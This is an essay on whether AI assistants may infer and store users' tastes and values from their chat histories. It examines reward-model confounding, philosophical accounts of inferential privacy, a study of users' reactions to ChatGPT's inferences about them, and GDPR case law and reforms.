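Even a deliberate and sincere choice can mislead a system that ignores the circumstances. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes this problem as confounding, where a hidden factor influences both what a user asks and which answer she prefers. Medical experts, for instance, ask about specialised topics, receive technical answers, and like them because they are experts. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour technical answers to such questions, even when a frightened patient is asking.

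Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this with a dataset in which some people had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The first group mostly wrote ordinary requests and the second mostly tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the aim was linked to the type of question. The researchers trained reward models on versions of the data in which this link was stronger or weaker, using artificial labels for the missing combinations, and included the aim behind each choice as an input. When each aim always came with its own type of question, a standard model predicted 64% of choices correctly for combinations that were in its training data and 55% for those that weren't. When aim and question type were unrelated, it predicted about 60% correctly for both sets of combinations.

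A model designed to ignore the kind of question did better when the training data contained an intermediate number of unfamiliar combinations, but not when it contained none. Real systems face a harder task because they aren't told the user's aim.

One person's log can also overrepresent some situations. If Mara mostly asks the assistant about work, and is usually in a hurry when she does, her hurry affects both what she asks and which drafts she chooses. The log holds little evidence about how she would like to hear bad news about her mother, but a system that has learned that she likes blunt answers will give her a blunt one then too.

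Features of the answers can also be correlated. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used answers in which truthfulness and obedience to instructions nearly always rose and fell together. The reward model ranked 68% of similar pairs correctly, but only 58% of pairs in which one answer was more truthful and the other more obedient. Length and tone are correlated in the same way in Mara's blunt drafts.

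Their remedies are to show people answers that differ in one respect at a time and to ask for a brief reason as well as a choice. Both would make the profile more accurate, though asking for reasons would also make it more intrusive.

### Is asking any better?

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that what people say about themselves is unreliable, because they describe the person they would like to be and their answers depend on how the question is asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values. Choices are better evidence, on this view, because they have consequences. Mara may say that she wants honest criticism of her writing and then pick the feedback that praises it every time. An assistant that took her at her word would be acting on her flattering description of herself.

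Rothbard (1956) defends one of the strongest versions of this view in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, holding that we should deduce people's specific desires from their real actions. But he also criticised Samuelson for assuming that preferences stay constant from one action to the next. On that account, Mara's choice of the blunt draft on Tuesday shows what she preferred on Tuesday, but does not support a note about her lasting priorities. Even this strong defence of learning from action is therefore of little use to a company that wants to infer values.

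The defence is right that behaviour can expose a mistake in what someone says about herself, but behaviour can't show how to correct it. If Mara says that her family comes first and keeps taking on extra work, she may care less about her family than she admits, she may care just as much but be failing to act on it, or she may need the money for them. The mismatch is a good reason to ask her about it, but not to replace her account with the system's own.

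### Tastes, tasks and values

How much this matters depends on what the system infers about the user. A taste is a liking for some feature, such as a blunt tone. If a user repeatedly chooses the blunter of two drafts that differ only in tone, that is good evidence of a taste for bluntness, and a wrong inference would result in a few irritating answers.

A preference about one task is narrower than a value, so a system needs less evidence to infer it. If Mara cuts an email to her landlord from three paragraphs to one, she has shown quite clearly, with a single edit, that she wants that email to be short. The system shouldn't infer from this that she also wants a letter of condolence to be short.

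Saying that someone holds a value is a much stronger claim than saying she has a preference, because a value by definition guides choices across many situations. The evidence has to come from different parts of her life and cover a long enough period that a bad month doesn't explain it. It should include occasions when acting on the value required her to give something up, since honesty is easy when the truth is pleasant, and it should include what she thinks of her own choices. Sen proposed that people also rank their preference rankings, so that someone can prefer one thing and wish she preferred another. For example, a smoker may want cigarettes and wish she didn't. Choices between drafts provide almost no evidence about these higher-level rankings, where many people would say their values lie.

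By these standards Mara's log supports "likes blunt answers about work". It doesn't support "cares more about honesty than comfort".

### Can a value be inaccurate in law?

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". A controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that are inaccurate, given the purposes for which it uses them. The Article 29 Working Party applies this requirement to every stage of profiling, from collecting the data to acting on the profile. Whether Mara cares more about honesty than comfort is harder to check than a date of birth, because no document records it.

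The company could argue that the note is only its system's assessment, and that an assessment can't be false in the way a date can. The CJEU's 2017 judgment in Nowak gives this some support. A trainee accountant who had failed an exam wanted to see his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, and that their accuracy depended on their purpose. Wrong answers were not inaccurate data, because the script was meant to show what he knew. The comments would be inaccurate if they did not record what the examiner thought. By analogy, a note that correctly records the system's conclusion would be accurate, even if that conclusion about Mara was wrong.

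That analogy is weak when the note reads as a plain statement about Mara. Everyone knows that an examiner's comment is a judgement, whereas the assistant treats its note as a fact and acts on it. The note can also be checked. If Mara regularly chooses comfort over honesty outside work, and rejects the description when she reads it, the note is wrong on any reasonable understanding of a value. In other cases her choices conflict with her own account of what she values, and there may be no fact that settles the matter. The fault in such a note is probably that it sounds too certain, which the company could fix by recording it as a tentative guess.

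Some errors are easier to establish because they don't depend on a philosophical account of values. Mara's partner may have typed half of the messages, or her priorities may have changed since she left a stressful job. If a company recorded conclusions based on her partner's messages or her old priorities as current information about Mara, its data would be inaccurate.

The purpose test in Nowak also counts against the company. The company could justify using the note to set the tone of its answers by showing that the note predicts which drafts she picks. But if it uses the same note to advise her on whether to leave her job, the note must accurately describe what she cares about, and predicting her choice of drafts is little evidence of that.

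## Is it wrong to infer someone's values even if no harm follows?

Suppose the note about Mara is right that she cares more about honesty than comfort, which the assistant inferred from her log. The company keeps the note secure, shows it to nobody, uses it only to give her better advice, and deletes it when she closes her account. She never finds out about it. If the company has still wronged her, it must be for some reason other than an error, a leak or a bad decision.

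People can wrong one another without doing harm. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2006) imagines letting himself into your home while you are out, napping in your bed on sheets he brought, and leaving no trace. You are no worse off, but he has wronged you, because the bed is yours and you didn't say he could use it. It is less clear that conclusions about Mara belong to her in the same way.

### Can reasoning breach someone's privacy?

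In 1975 the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that you can violate someone's right to privacy by looking at or listening to them, but not simply by knowing something about them. She also thought that people can give up the right by accident, for example by leaving a private picture where visitors can hardly help seeing it.

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, reply that nobody can waive a right without meaning to, so someone who discloses one fact has not waived her right over everything a reader could deduce from it. In their main example, an actress, Annabel, posts her DNA sequence online to promote medical research, not realising that it reveals a rare disorder she has kept secret. A researcher works this out and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think that he violates her privacy, and that someone who merely made the effort to deduce her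 condition would infringe it. By an infringement, they mean an act that goes against a person's right but may still be justified overall.

They limit this duty to information that one has reason to think the person wanted to keep private. On that test, software that detects flu from public tweets is acceptable, because few people want to hide that they have flu. Samaritans Radar, an app that a suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014, fails the test. It scanned tweets for signs of distress and alerted followers who had signed up, without asking the people who wrote the tweets. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. After protests, it took the app down permanently, nine days after the launch.

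The argument applies at least as well to Mara, who sent her messages to one company rather than publishing them. She told the assistant that she sleeps badly, so it infringes no right of hers by knowing that. The company has no reason to think she would hide her liking for blunt answers. But if the assistant noticed that she had stopped mentioning her partner and concluded that the relationship was failing, it would have learned without her consent something that most people want to disclose in their own time.

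It is harder to say whether inferring someone's values is wrong, because Rumbold and Wilson make an exception for judgements of character. Other people decide whether someone is wise, modest or morally upstanding, so this is not a private fact that she can share or withhold. If "cares more about honesty than comfort" is a judgement of that sort, the assistant may make it freely. But a person can also keep a value to herself. Mara may know, without ever having told anyone, that she would give up her Sundays with her mother before she gave up her job, and nobody else can settle that by judging her. The exception therefore seems to fit the judgement that someone is honest better than the judgement that she puts honesty first.

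Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, rejects the whole approach. Mainz's Inference Principle is that anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anybody's right to privacy. In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realising that this means his kidneys have failed. Tom knows what dialysis is for, so he infers the kidney failure. He learned both facts legitimately, and it is hard to see how combining them could violate Smith's rights. Mainz compares this to Robert Nozick's theory of property, on which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point.

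Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view asks too much of people. Tim, a data scientist, knows that owners of a certain pickup truck are very likely to vote Republican. His new neighbour Jones owns one and loves to talk about it, but wants to keep his vote private. If Tim knows he can't help inferring how Jones votes, Rumbold and Wilson's view seems to require him to avoid looking at the truck or hearing Jones talk about it.

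This objection is weaker against a company, which can decide what its systems infer and keep. A language model is a partial exception, because it may infer Mara's mood from her messages whether or not anyone wants it to, much as a friend would. But the company can still choose not to store that inference.

The comparison with Nozick doesn't settle the matter either, because just steps lead to a just result only if every step is just, and inference is one of the steps. Mainz defends the claim that inference is just mainly by arguing that merely having a thought can't violate anyone's rights. That is persuasive about Tom, but a company that builds a system to draw conclusions about its customers and stores the results has done more than think. Mainz replies that using a computer makes no difference, since Tim could do nothing wrong by having a machine-learning model predict Jones's vote and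 reading the answer. But Tim has also done more than think, so the argument about thoughts can't explain why he is innocent. Mainz's reply then rests on the intuition that Tim has done nothing wrong, which weakens if he runs the model on the whole town and keeps a list.

Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, argues that the reasons against ordinary intrusions, such as X-raying someone's safe, also apply to statistical inference. One reason is that an intruder may uncover something that he or others could later abuse. This risk can make the intrusion wrong even if no abuse follows, just as speeding past a school is wrong even if the driver hits nobody. The risk remains when the intruder is uncertain of what he has learned, because an estimate that Mara is 89% likely to hold some political view could expose her to much the same treatment as knowing that she holds it.

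On this account, inferring someone's values can be wrong even if it does no harm, but only because it could have done harm. The complaint therefore weakens as the company's safeguards improve, and little of it remains if the company does keep Mara's note secure and then delete it.

### A friend, a doctor and an assistant

Mara would probably be pleased if a friend worked out over the years that she puts honesty first. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers an explanation of why people can welcome one person knowing something about them but not another. It holds that every social setting has norms for how information should flow. These depend on the type of information, the roles of its subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which the sender passes it on. A flow that breaks these norms breaches privacy, even if the information was never secret.

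Munch quotes a related point that James Rachels made in 1975. If someone is our doctor, Rachels wrote, "it literally is his business to keep track of our health", whereas a stranger who asks about it can expect a refusal. Munch's own explanation is that people who enter a relationship commit themselves to its norms, and anyone who ignores those norms fails to respect that commitment.

The company resembles neither a friend nor a doctor very closely:

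| | A friend | A doctor | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many people does it learn about? | A few | Hundreds or thousands | Often millions |
| What does it remember? | Whatever stuck | What goes in the records | Potentially every message |
| What does Mara know about it? | A great deal | Little, apart from what doctors do | Very little |
| Who else can use what it learns? | Whoever the friend tells | Mostly other medical staff, who owe her confidentiality | Whoever the company lets in, or whoever breaks in |

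Doctors know far more about their patients than their patients know about them, and most patients want their doctor to keep records. So neither knowing more about someone than they know about you nor keeping that knowledge for a long time can be enough to make the company's knowledge objectionable. Patients accept both because a doctor's role has limits. Mara's doctor learns about her health in order to treat it, and risks a career by gossiping about it. A note in her file about how she probably votes would be out of place even if nobody ever read it. A friend is bound by looser rules but forgets things, sees only part of her life, and has usually confided in her too.

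Whether scale matters is more disputed. Mainz sees no principled difference between one person guessing a friend's politics and Facebook guessing the politics of many people. That may be right about each guess taken separately, but a company with millions of users can find correlations that no friend would notice. Mara has a fair idea of what a friend might infer from an evening's conversation, so she can choose what to reveal. She can't do that with a company, because she doesn't know what it might infer from three months of messages.

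The company is closer to the doctor than to the friend, but nobody has agreed what its role is. Mara asks the assistant about spreadsheets, her mother and her insomnia, so almost anything about her might help it answer one of her questions. This is a problem for Nissenbaum's theory, which depends on a setting having norms. If the norms are just whatever people have got used to, a company can create them by doing as it likes for long enough. Nissenbaum therefore judges norms by how well they serve the purposes of the setting. Medical confidentiality passes this test because patients who trust it tell their doctors the truth. A norm that lets assistants store conclusions about people's values would pass only if it helped users get good advice and didn't make them wary of asking.

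In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) defend a version of this approach against the idea that AI can infer "everything from everything". If it could, there would be little point in protecting some types of data more than others. They reply that many such inferences involve "conceptual overfitting", in which developers force a complicated concept to fit data that represent it poorly or not at all. Inferring Mara's values from her choices between drafts would be a good example. Engelmann and Nissenbaum would still consider the type of data, along with who is sharing the information and what it is for.

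### Judging Mara by what strangers did

Mara could also complain that the assistant hasn't really judged her, because it relies partly on what other users did. Mühlhoff (2022) uses the term "predictive privacy" for what is at stake when a model compares one person's data with patterns found in other people's. Mühlhoff holds that using the resulting predictions to support decisions about someone violates her privacy, even if nobody has stolen or de-anonymised her data.

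However, nearly all judgements about people rely on comparisons with others. The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011) argues that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information one can reasonably get, including statistics. By that standard, a profile made from Mara's own choices is much better than one made from her age and postcode. But the standard also gives the company a reason to collect more information about her, so reducing stereotyping in this way makes the intrusion worse.

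Benjamin Eidelson ties individuality to autonomy. On his account, we treat someone as an individual if we give reasonable weight to the evidence of how she has shaped her own life and don't treat her future choices as though they were not up to her. An assistant that builds a profile from Mara's acts does well on the first condition, but it fails the second if it assumes that she will always want what she wanted in the spring and hides everything else from her.

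The two-type example shows how much a profile of this kind borrows from strangers. Each time Mara picks a blunt draft, the odds that she is the blunt type double. The starting odds come entirely from other users:

| Blunt drafts in a row | If half of users are the blunt type | If one in ten is |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 47% |
| 6 | 98% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99% |

By the tenth choice, Mara's own behaviour outweighs everyone else's, so it hardly matters who else uses the product. In this respect, a long log keeps her from being judged by the group.

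More evidence of Mara's choices doesn't help with conclusions that go beyond them. However many blunt drafts she picked, the system's guess about her view on taxes would still depend on how common that view is among other users of the blunt type. The types also come from other people, so if Mara is unlike either type, more evidence will only raise the system's confidence in the wrong description.

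Some people described in these profiles have no log because they have never used the assistant. For example, it may have concluded from Mara's messages that her mother, who has never used it, is lonely and becoming forgetful. Mainz would see no violation, since we all form opinions about people from what their relatives tell us. By Rumbold and Wilson's standard, Mara's mother has not waived her right to privacy, and the company has good reason to think that she would want this kept private.

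### Can a belief wrong someone?

Thomson denied that anyone violates your rights just by knowing something about you, but the philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about. Basu and Mark Schroeder (2018) imagine a recovering alcoholic who has been sober for eight months. She doesn't drink at a reception, but somebody spills wine on her sleeve. Her spouse smells it when she gets home, and she can see that her spouse thinks she has started drinking again. Even if the spouse never mentions it, she may feel she deserves an apology. Basu and Schroeder suggest that a belief that could wrong someone in this way needs more evidence than usual to be justified.

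By that standard, the assistant needs little evidence for "likes blunt answers" and a great deal for "uses her mother as an excuse not to change jobs". The second would be an ugly thing to believe about Mara on weak evidence, even if it didn't change the advice she got. The note about honesty is neither false nor demeaning, so it probably doesn't wrong her on this account.

It's also doubtful whether anybody believes what is in Mara's profile. The spouse's suspicion hurts because it comes from someone whose good opinion matters. If no employee reads Mara's profile, perhaps nobody at the company thinks badly of her, and she may not care what a database contains. So Basu's argument is hard to apply to software, at least until the assistant treats her in a way that reveals the unflattering inference.

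However, the argument is easier to apply to a company in one respect. Munch suggests that respecting someone's privacy may sometimes require us to suspend judgement about them, but accepts that this assumes people can control what they believe, which many philosophers doubt. A company can control what it records by setting its system not to store certain kinds of conclusion.

*Analogous Wrongs* (Schneider 2024) proposes that a privacy violation consists in knowing or believing something about a person for illicit reasons, just as direct discrimination consists in treating someone worse for an illicit reason, such as her race or sex. This view may suit AI systems better than Basu's, because it concerns how they reach their conclusions. If an assistant concluded that Mara puts her family first partly because it had inferred that she is a woman, its reason would be objectionable even if the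 conclusion were true. With a user vector, though, even the company might be unable to tell what the reason was.

### Losing control of how one is known

Andrei Marmor (2015), whose account Rumbold and Wilson adopt for exposition, bases privacy on people's interest in reasonable control over how they present themselves. This includes the ability to show different sides of themselves to different people. Mara is calm at work and patient with her mother. She is frightened only at one in the morning, when she is alone with the assistant. A single profile combines these sides of her, so what she wrote at night can affect the answer to a question she asks at her desk.

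Marmor's word "reasonable" matters because nobody can dictate what others think of them. In one of Rumbold and Wilson's examples, a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a cordon bleu chef, then serves a coq au vin from which the guest can't help concluding otherwise. Mara likewise has no right to have the assistant accept every description she gives of herself, but she does have a claim to some say over which parts of her life are brought together.

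If nobody at the company reads the profile, the only candidate for an audience is the assistant, but Mara deals with it every day. With people, she could change how they see her by starting afresh with another doctor, or by behaving differently until her friends noticed. It's hard to outgrow a profile if you don't know what is in it or that it exists. She loses something even when every answer is helpful, though the loss is trivial if the profile contains only her taste in tone, and more serious if it contains a view of what her life is about.

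### What ChatGPT users thought

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, 15 of whom used language models daily, what a language model could infer about them. Each participant uploaded their ChatGPT history to a tool that extracted facts from their messages and then drew further conclusions about their identity, psychological traits, interests, behaviour, relationships and goals. Participants chose one conclusion of each kind that stood out to them, and the tool added the most sensitive of the rest. Participants then rated the resulting 215 conclusions from 1 to 5 on measures such as how accurate, intrusive and surprising they were.

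On the whole, participants were more curious than upset. Their comfort averaged 3.97, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest for the 23 conclusions that people found both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.74, compared with 3.17 for those they found intrusive but not surprising. One woman, on seeing that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't expected the system to infer it from what she had said. This is the complaint that Rumbold and Wilson make on Annabel's behalf.

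Participants rated 166 conclusions as accurate, but they did not think 23 of those were useful for the system to know. Twelve of the 18 participants objected to conclusions that fell outside what they mainly used ChatGPT for. One of them used it mostly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family or emotions. Participants also tended to reject conclusions drawn from material they had shared only to get a task done. Mara, too, chose between drafts only to get a task done.

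Their comfort depended heavily on who would use the conclusion, and for what:

| Use of the conclusion | All conclusions | About interests | About relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI platform improves future conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers target adverts | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Third-party tools act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

These ratings fit Nissenbaum's theory well, but each question paired one recipient with one use, so the ratings can't show whether the recipient or the use mattered more. The sample was small, fairly young and very familiar with AI, and people who dislike such inferences may be less willing to upload their chat history to a study of them. But the tool deliberately picked sensitive conclusions for half of the ratings, which probably lowered the average. Monteiro and colleagues note that their tool only approximates what a company's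 system might infer.

Even a large and representative survey couldn't settle whether it is wrong to make these inferences. People can be comfortable with something that wrongs them because they have got used to it or see no alternative. One participant was comfortable with the platform's use of the conclusions because they had "consented and signed away that violation", which suggests they still saw it as a violation. People can also feel uneasy about something that wrongs no one. And if Mara has a right that the company not draw some conclusion about her, drawing it violates that right even if most users wouldn't mind.

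Users' attitudes matter a good deal on Rumbold and Wilson's theory, because a company's duty depends on what it has reason to think people want kept private. A company that has read this study has reason to think users would mind conclusions about their relationships. On Mainz's theory, the ratings are irrelevant, because an inference from legitimately obtained information doesn't violate anyone's right to privacy, however the person feels about it. The study also provides little evidence about secret profiles, because all the participants had agreed to look at theirs.

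### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2019) proposed a legal remedy. They argued that EU law gives people less control over inferred data than over data they supply, and suggested a "right to reasonable inferences" to fill the gap. It would apply to high-risk inferences, meaning those that threaten a person's privacy or reputation and are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions. The controller would have to justify such an inference in advance by showing that:

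- the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
- the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question;
- the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference that she thought unreasonable.

Mara's taste for blunt answers is not high-risk, so the company could infer it without any of this. The note about honesty might well count as high-risk if the assistant used it to advise her on changing jobs. The note would be relevant to that advice, and it is probably acceptable to look at her choices between drafts, but they aren't reliable evidence of a value. The note would therefore fail even though it is true, because the company was right by luck. Even when no harm follows, the wrong is plausibly that the company treated a guess about what matters most to Mara as something it knew.

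Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposal faces several objections. Mainz concludes that if the law is to follow morality, it should probably not be extended to inferences from legitimately obtained information. The legal scholar Daniel Solove would have privacy law regulate by harm and risk instead of by type of data, which would leave little reason to regulate an inference that carries neither. To apply the word "acceptable", a regulator would have to decide whether a company may learn about someone's values from messages she wrote in the middle of the night, and philosophers disagree about that. The CJEU's later rulings on indirectly revealed traits have also narrowed the gap in the law.

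The proposal is also harder to apply to a language model than to a credit score, where one method produces one kind of conclusion about everybody. A language model may draw dozens of conclusions in a single conversation, and nobody could justify each of them beforehand. The company could still justify the kinds of conclusion it allows the system to store, which would cover the note about honesty but not a passing guess that Mara is tired.

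*People Should Have a Right Not to Be Subjected to AI Profiling* (2023) defends a stricter rule, under which nobody could use AI to profile people from publicly available data without their explicit informed consent, however reliable the method. Evidence that models may be able to predict depression from social media posts prompted the proposal. The paper replies to Holm, who objects that people sometimes have reason to prefer social control based on accurate predictions, and that it is unfair to burden them with deciding whether to consent.

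## Can consent, or anything else, justify the inference?

A rule against profiling Mara without her consent would protect her only if she could genuinely give or refuse it. European law doesn't require consent for all profiling. A company that wants to learn from Mara's log could realistically rely on three of the GDPR's six legal bases: her consent, its contract with her, or its legitimate interests. If the log contains special category data, the company also needs an exception under Article 9.

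### What each legal basis requires

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It also requires a clear affirmative act, so neither a pre-ticked box nor a setting that Mara never touched counts. Signing up for the service isn't consent either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 2/2019* (2019), which cover contracts for online services, describe accepting terms of service and consenting to the use of data as entirely different concepts that users and companies tend to confuse. They also repeat an older warning that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague.

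The contract basis covers processing that is necessary to perform a contract with the person. If Mara asks the assistant to summarise a letter, the company has to process the letter. But the EDPB interprets "necessary" strictly. Processing isn't necessary if the company could realistically provide the service in a less intrusive way. It also doesn't become necessary just because it is useful or the small print mentions it.

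Legitimate interest puts the work on the company instead of Mara. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), finalised in November 2026, the company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest and need the data to pursue it. Mara's interests and rights must not outweigh that interest. The company should assess and document all this before it starts. The EDPB warns against treating legitimate interest as a last resort, but also against choosing it because it looks less demanding than the alternatives.

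### What the Court said about Facebook

The leading case on all three bases is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, which the CJEU decided in July 2023. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Facebook to stop combining what people did on Facebook with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other companies' websites unless users consented. Facebook argued, among other things, that its contract with users required it to personalise what they saw.

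According to the text of the ruling in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency, a company can rely on a contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing is "objectively indispensable" to something integral to that contract, so that the contract's main purpose could not be achieved without it. Clifford Chance's *ECJ in Facebook ruling clarifies interplay between EU competition law and data* (2023) quotes the Court's view that personalised content is useful to the user but "does not appear to be necessary". The Court reasoned that Facebook could offer people an equivalent service without personalisation.

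According to SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find when examining an*, the Court held that Facebook could not justify personalised advertising as a legitimate interest, even though advertising pays for the service. The Court reasoned that people who use a free social network don't reasonably expect the company to use their data in this way without their consent. It also doubted that improving the product could justify processing on such a scale.

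That left consent, which Facebook's dominance of its market did not automatically invalidate. Dominance was still an important factor in deciding whether users had consented freely, and Facebook had to prove that they had. The Court added that users must be able to refuse processing that the contract doesn't require and still use the service. If necessary, the company may charge an appropriate fee for a version without that processing.

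### Is an assistant different from a feed?

Personalisation is easier to justify as necessary for an assistant than for a social media feed. A social network can work without it by showing posts in order of date, but an assistant can't draft an email in Mara's style without knowing how she writes. Privacy World's *When is it necessary to process personal data to perform a contract* (2019) explains that, under the EDPB's guidelines, personalisation may be necessary where it is an "intrinsic and expected" part of the service, but not where it is merely meant to increase engagement.

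The claim is weaker for preferences that the assistant infers without being asked. ChatGPT still works when users turn its memory off, which suggests that memory is not indispensable to the contract. An assistant that doesn't know Mara likes blunt answers can still answer her questions, and she can tell it to get to the point. Facebook is a fairly close comparison here, because in both cases the person can get much the same service without being profiled.

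A company could try to change this by advertising and selling an assistant whose whole purpose is to get to know its user. People would then expect the assistant to draw conclusions about them, and the contract might cover more of those conclusions. The EDPB's approach limits this tactic, because a company can't make an inference necessary just by writing it into the contract. But the EDPB also considers what an average user expects, which companies help to shape.

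A different legal basis may therefore fit each use of the same log:

| What the company does | Most plausible legal basis |
|---|---|
| Reads Mara's question in order to answer it | Contract |
| Remembers a fact because she asked it to | Contract |
| Infers that she likes blunt answers | Legitimate interest or consent |
| Trains a model for everybody on her chats | Legitimate interest or consent |
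| Infers and stores her political views | Consent, which must also be explicit under Article 9 |

The company could probably show a legitimate interest in inferring her taste in tone. It wants to give better answers, the inference is hardly intrusive, and most users would expect something like it. The weak point in its case is necessity, because the Court asks whether a less restrictive method would be just as effective, and a simple setting for tone might be. The company could reply that few people would find the setting or know in advance which tone they prefer.

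Training a model for everybody is more contentious because Mara herself benefits little from it. The Court's doubts about product improvement count against the company, but they concerned data that Facebook gathered from all over the internet. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on Europeans' public posts, and accepted in preliminary proceedings that Meta could rely on legitimate interest.

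### Explicit consent for sensitive data

Neither a contract nor a legitimate interest is an exception to Article 9. The EDPB notes that if none of the more specialised exceptions applies, the company needs explicit consent. Mara then has to clearly state that she agrees to that particular use, for example by ticking a box beside a sentence that mentions her health.

One exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public". The Court held in the Facebook case that they must have explicitly chosen to make the data available to an unlimited number of people. Mara told one assistant, in private, that she sleeps badly, so the exception doesn't apply.

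The Court also said that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the prohibition applies to the whole set. A chat log is a good example. On a strict reading, the company could need an Article 9 exception for everything it collected with Mara's single message about insomnia. The company could reply that modern models can pick out sensitive messages as they arrive, but it would then have to do so reliably.

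Explicit consent can't solve the problem of Mara's mother either, because Mara can consent to the use of her own health data but not her mother's. Taken literally, the rule would stop the assistant from helping anyone look after a sick parent, which its drafters surely didn't intend. Still, using what Mara says about her mother to answer a question is very different from keeping a note about her mother afterwards.

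### When must the company tell her?

People can't make much use of their rights if they don't know that a company is watching what they do. Article 13 of the GDPR requires a company that collects data from a person to inform them when it does so. Article 14, which covers data obtained elsewhere, often allows the company up to a month and has wider exceptions. Companies might have argued that Article 14 applies to the record of Mara's pauses and mouse movements because they generate it themselves, whereas she gives them her messages.

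The Court's ruling of December 2025 makes that argument hard to defend. A Stockholm transport company put body cameras on its ticket inspectors and argued that it collected the footage indirectly. According to the Court's press release, *GDPR* (2025), data obtained by observing someone count as collected directly from that person, even if the person didn't knowingly provide them or do anything in particular. The company must therefore give the most important information immediately, for example on a warning sign, and can put the rest somewhere easy to find.

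The formal ruling in the CJEU's *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2025) mentions only body cameras on public transport, but its reasoning isn't specific to cameras. A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* explains that when a person must be informed depends on the source of the data, not on how far the person took part. On that reasoning, a company that records how long Mara hesitates over two drafts has collected that information from her and must tell her at the time.

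Notice at collection is limited because the company gives it before drawing any conclusions from the data. The company can tell Mara that it will use her choices to infer her preferences, and must do so if that is the purpose, but it can't tell her that in three months it will decide she is lonely.

### The EU's plan for AI

The law on legal bases may soon change. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed an article stating that companies may develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The EU's data protection regulators saw no need for it, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Council, which represents the member states, at first rejected the article in a draft, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported in April 2026. Six months later the Council put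 a version of it back.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the Council's position of 21 October. A new Article 88bis would allow companies to process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The company would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned, who could object. A narrower exception would cover sensitive data that end up in training data incidentally. The company couldn't collect such data deliberately and would have to delete any it found. If deletion were technically impossible, it would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs and away from third parties.

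This exception would be little help to a company that uses what Mara says about her sleep to advise her. According to a draft in the Council of the EU's *Consultation on Omnibus VII (GDPR/P2B/ePrivacy) Digital rules* (2026), the exception is for sensitive data the company doesn't need. In the same document, Spain proposed also requiring companies to prevent leftover data from being used to infer sensitive facts about identifiable people. A company whose assistant deliberately uses Mara's insomnia would still need her explicit consent.

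In its statement on the vote, *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that companies would automatically be assumed to have an interest that overrides people's rights. It also complains that the safeguards the Council mentions, including the right to object, already apply to everyone.

That last complaint is largely justified. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, whereas the Council's text refers to the existing right, under which a company can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds. But noyb's claim that companies would win automatically is hard to reconcile with Cornelißen's account, in which the balancing test remains. The teachers' federation ETUCE makes a more careful version of the same point in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a response to a leaked September draft. It fears that naming AI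 development as a legitimate interest would create a presumption in its favour and bias the balancing test before anyone had looked at the facts.

Supporters say that the change mostly writes down what companies already do. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) confirm that private companies often rely on legitimate interest when they collect training data from the web. In *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, the law firm Noerr welcomes the Commission's version because it would reduce legal uncertainty and the need for consent, which Noerr considers barely workable in practice. The Council's draft adds that AI development can benefit the people whose data it uses, for instance when a developer needs the data to find and remove bias. White reports that ministers also expect lower costs for business.

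The argument about consent is convincing for a developer that scrapes the web, because the developer never deals with most of the people whose data it collects. It is much less convincing for Mara's assistant, which could ask her at any time. It is also not obvious why AI should have its own rule. Latvia objected that the GDPR is supposed to treat all technologies alike. Under the Council's plan, an insurer that profiles drivers with a machine-learning model could rely on the new article, while a competitor using an old-fashioned scorecard might not be able to.

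Even people whose employers might benefit are divided over whether AI should be allowed to use personal data without consent. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance staff in Irish financial services opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without first obtaining consent. The survey was small and covered one industry, but its respondents deal with the rules every day.

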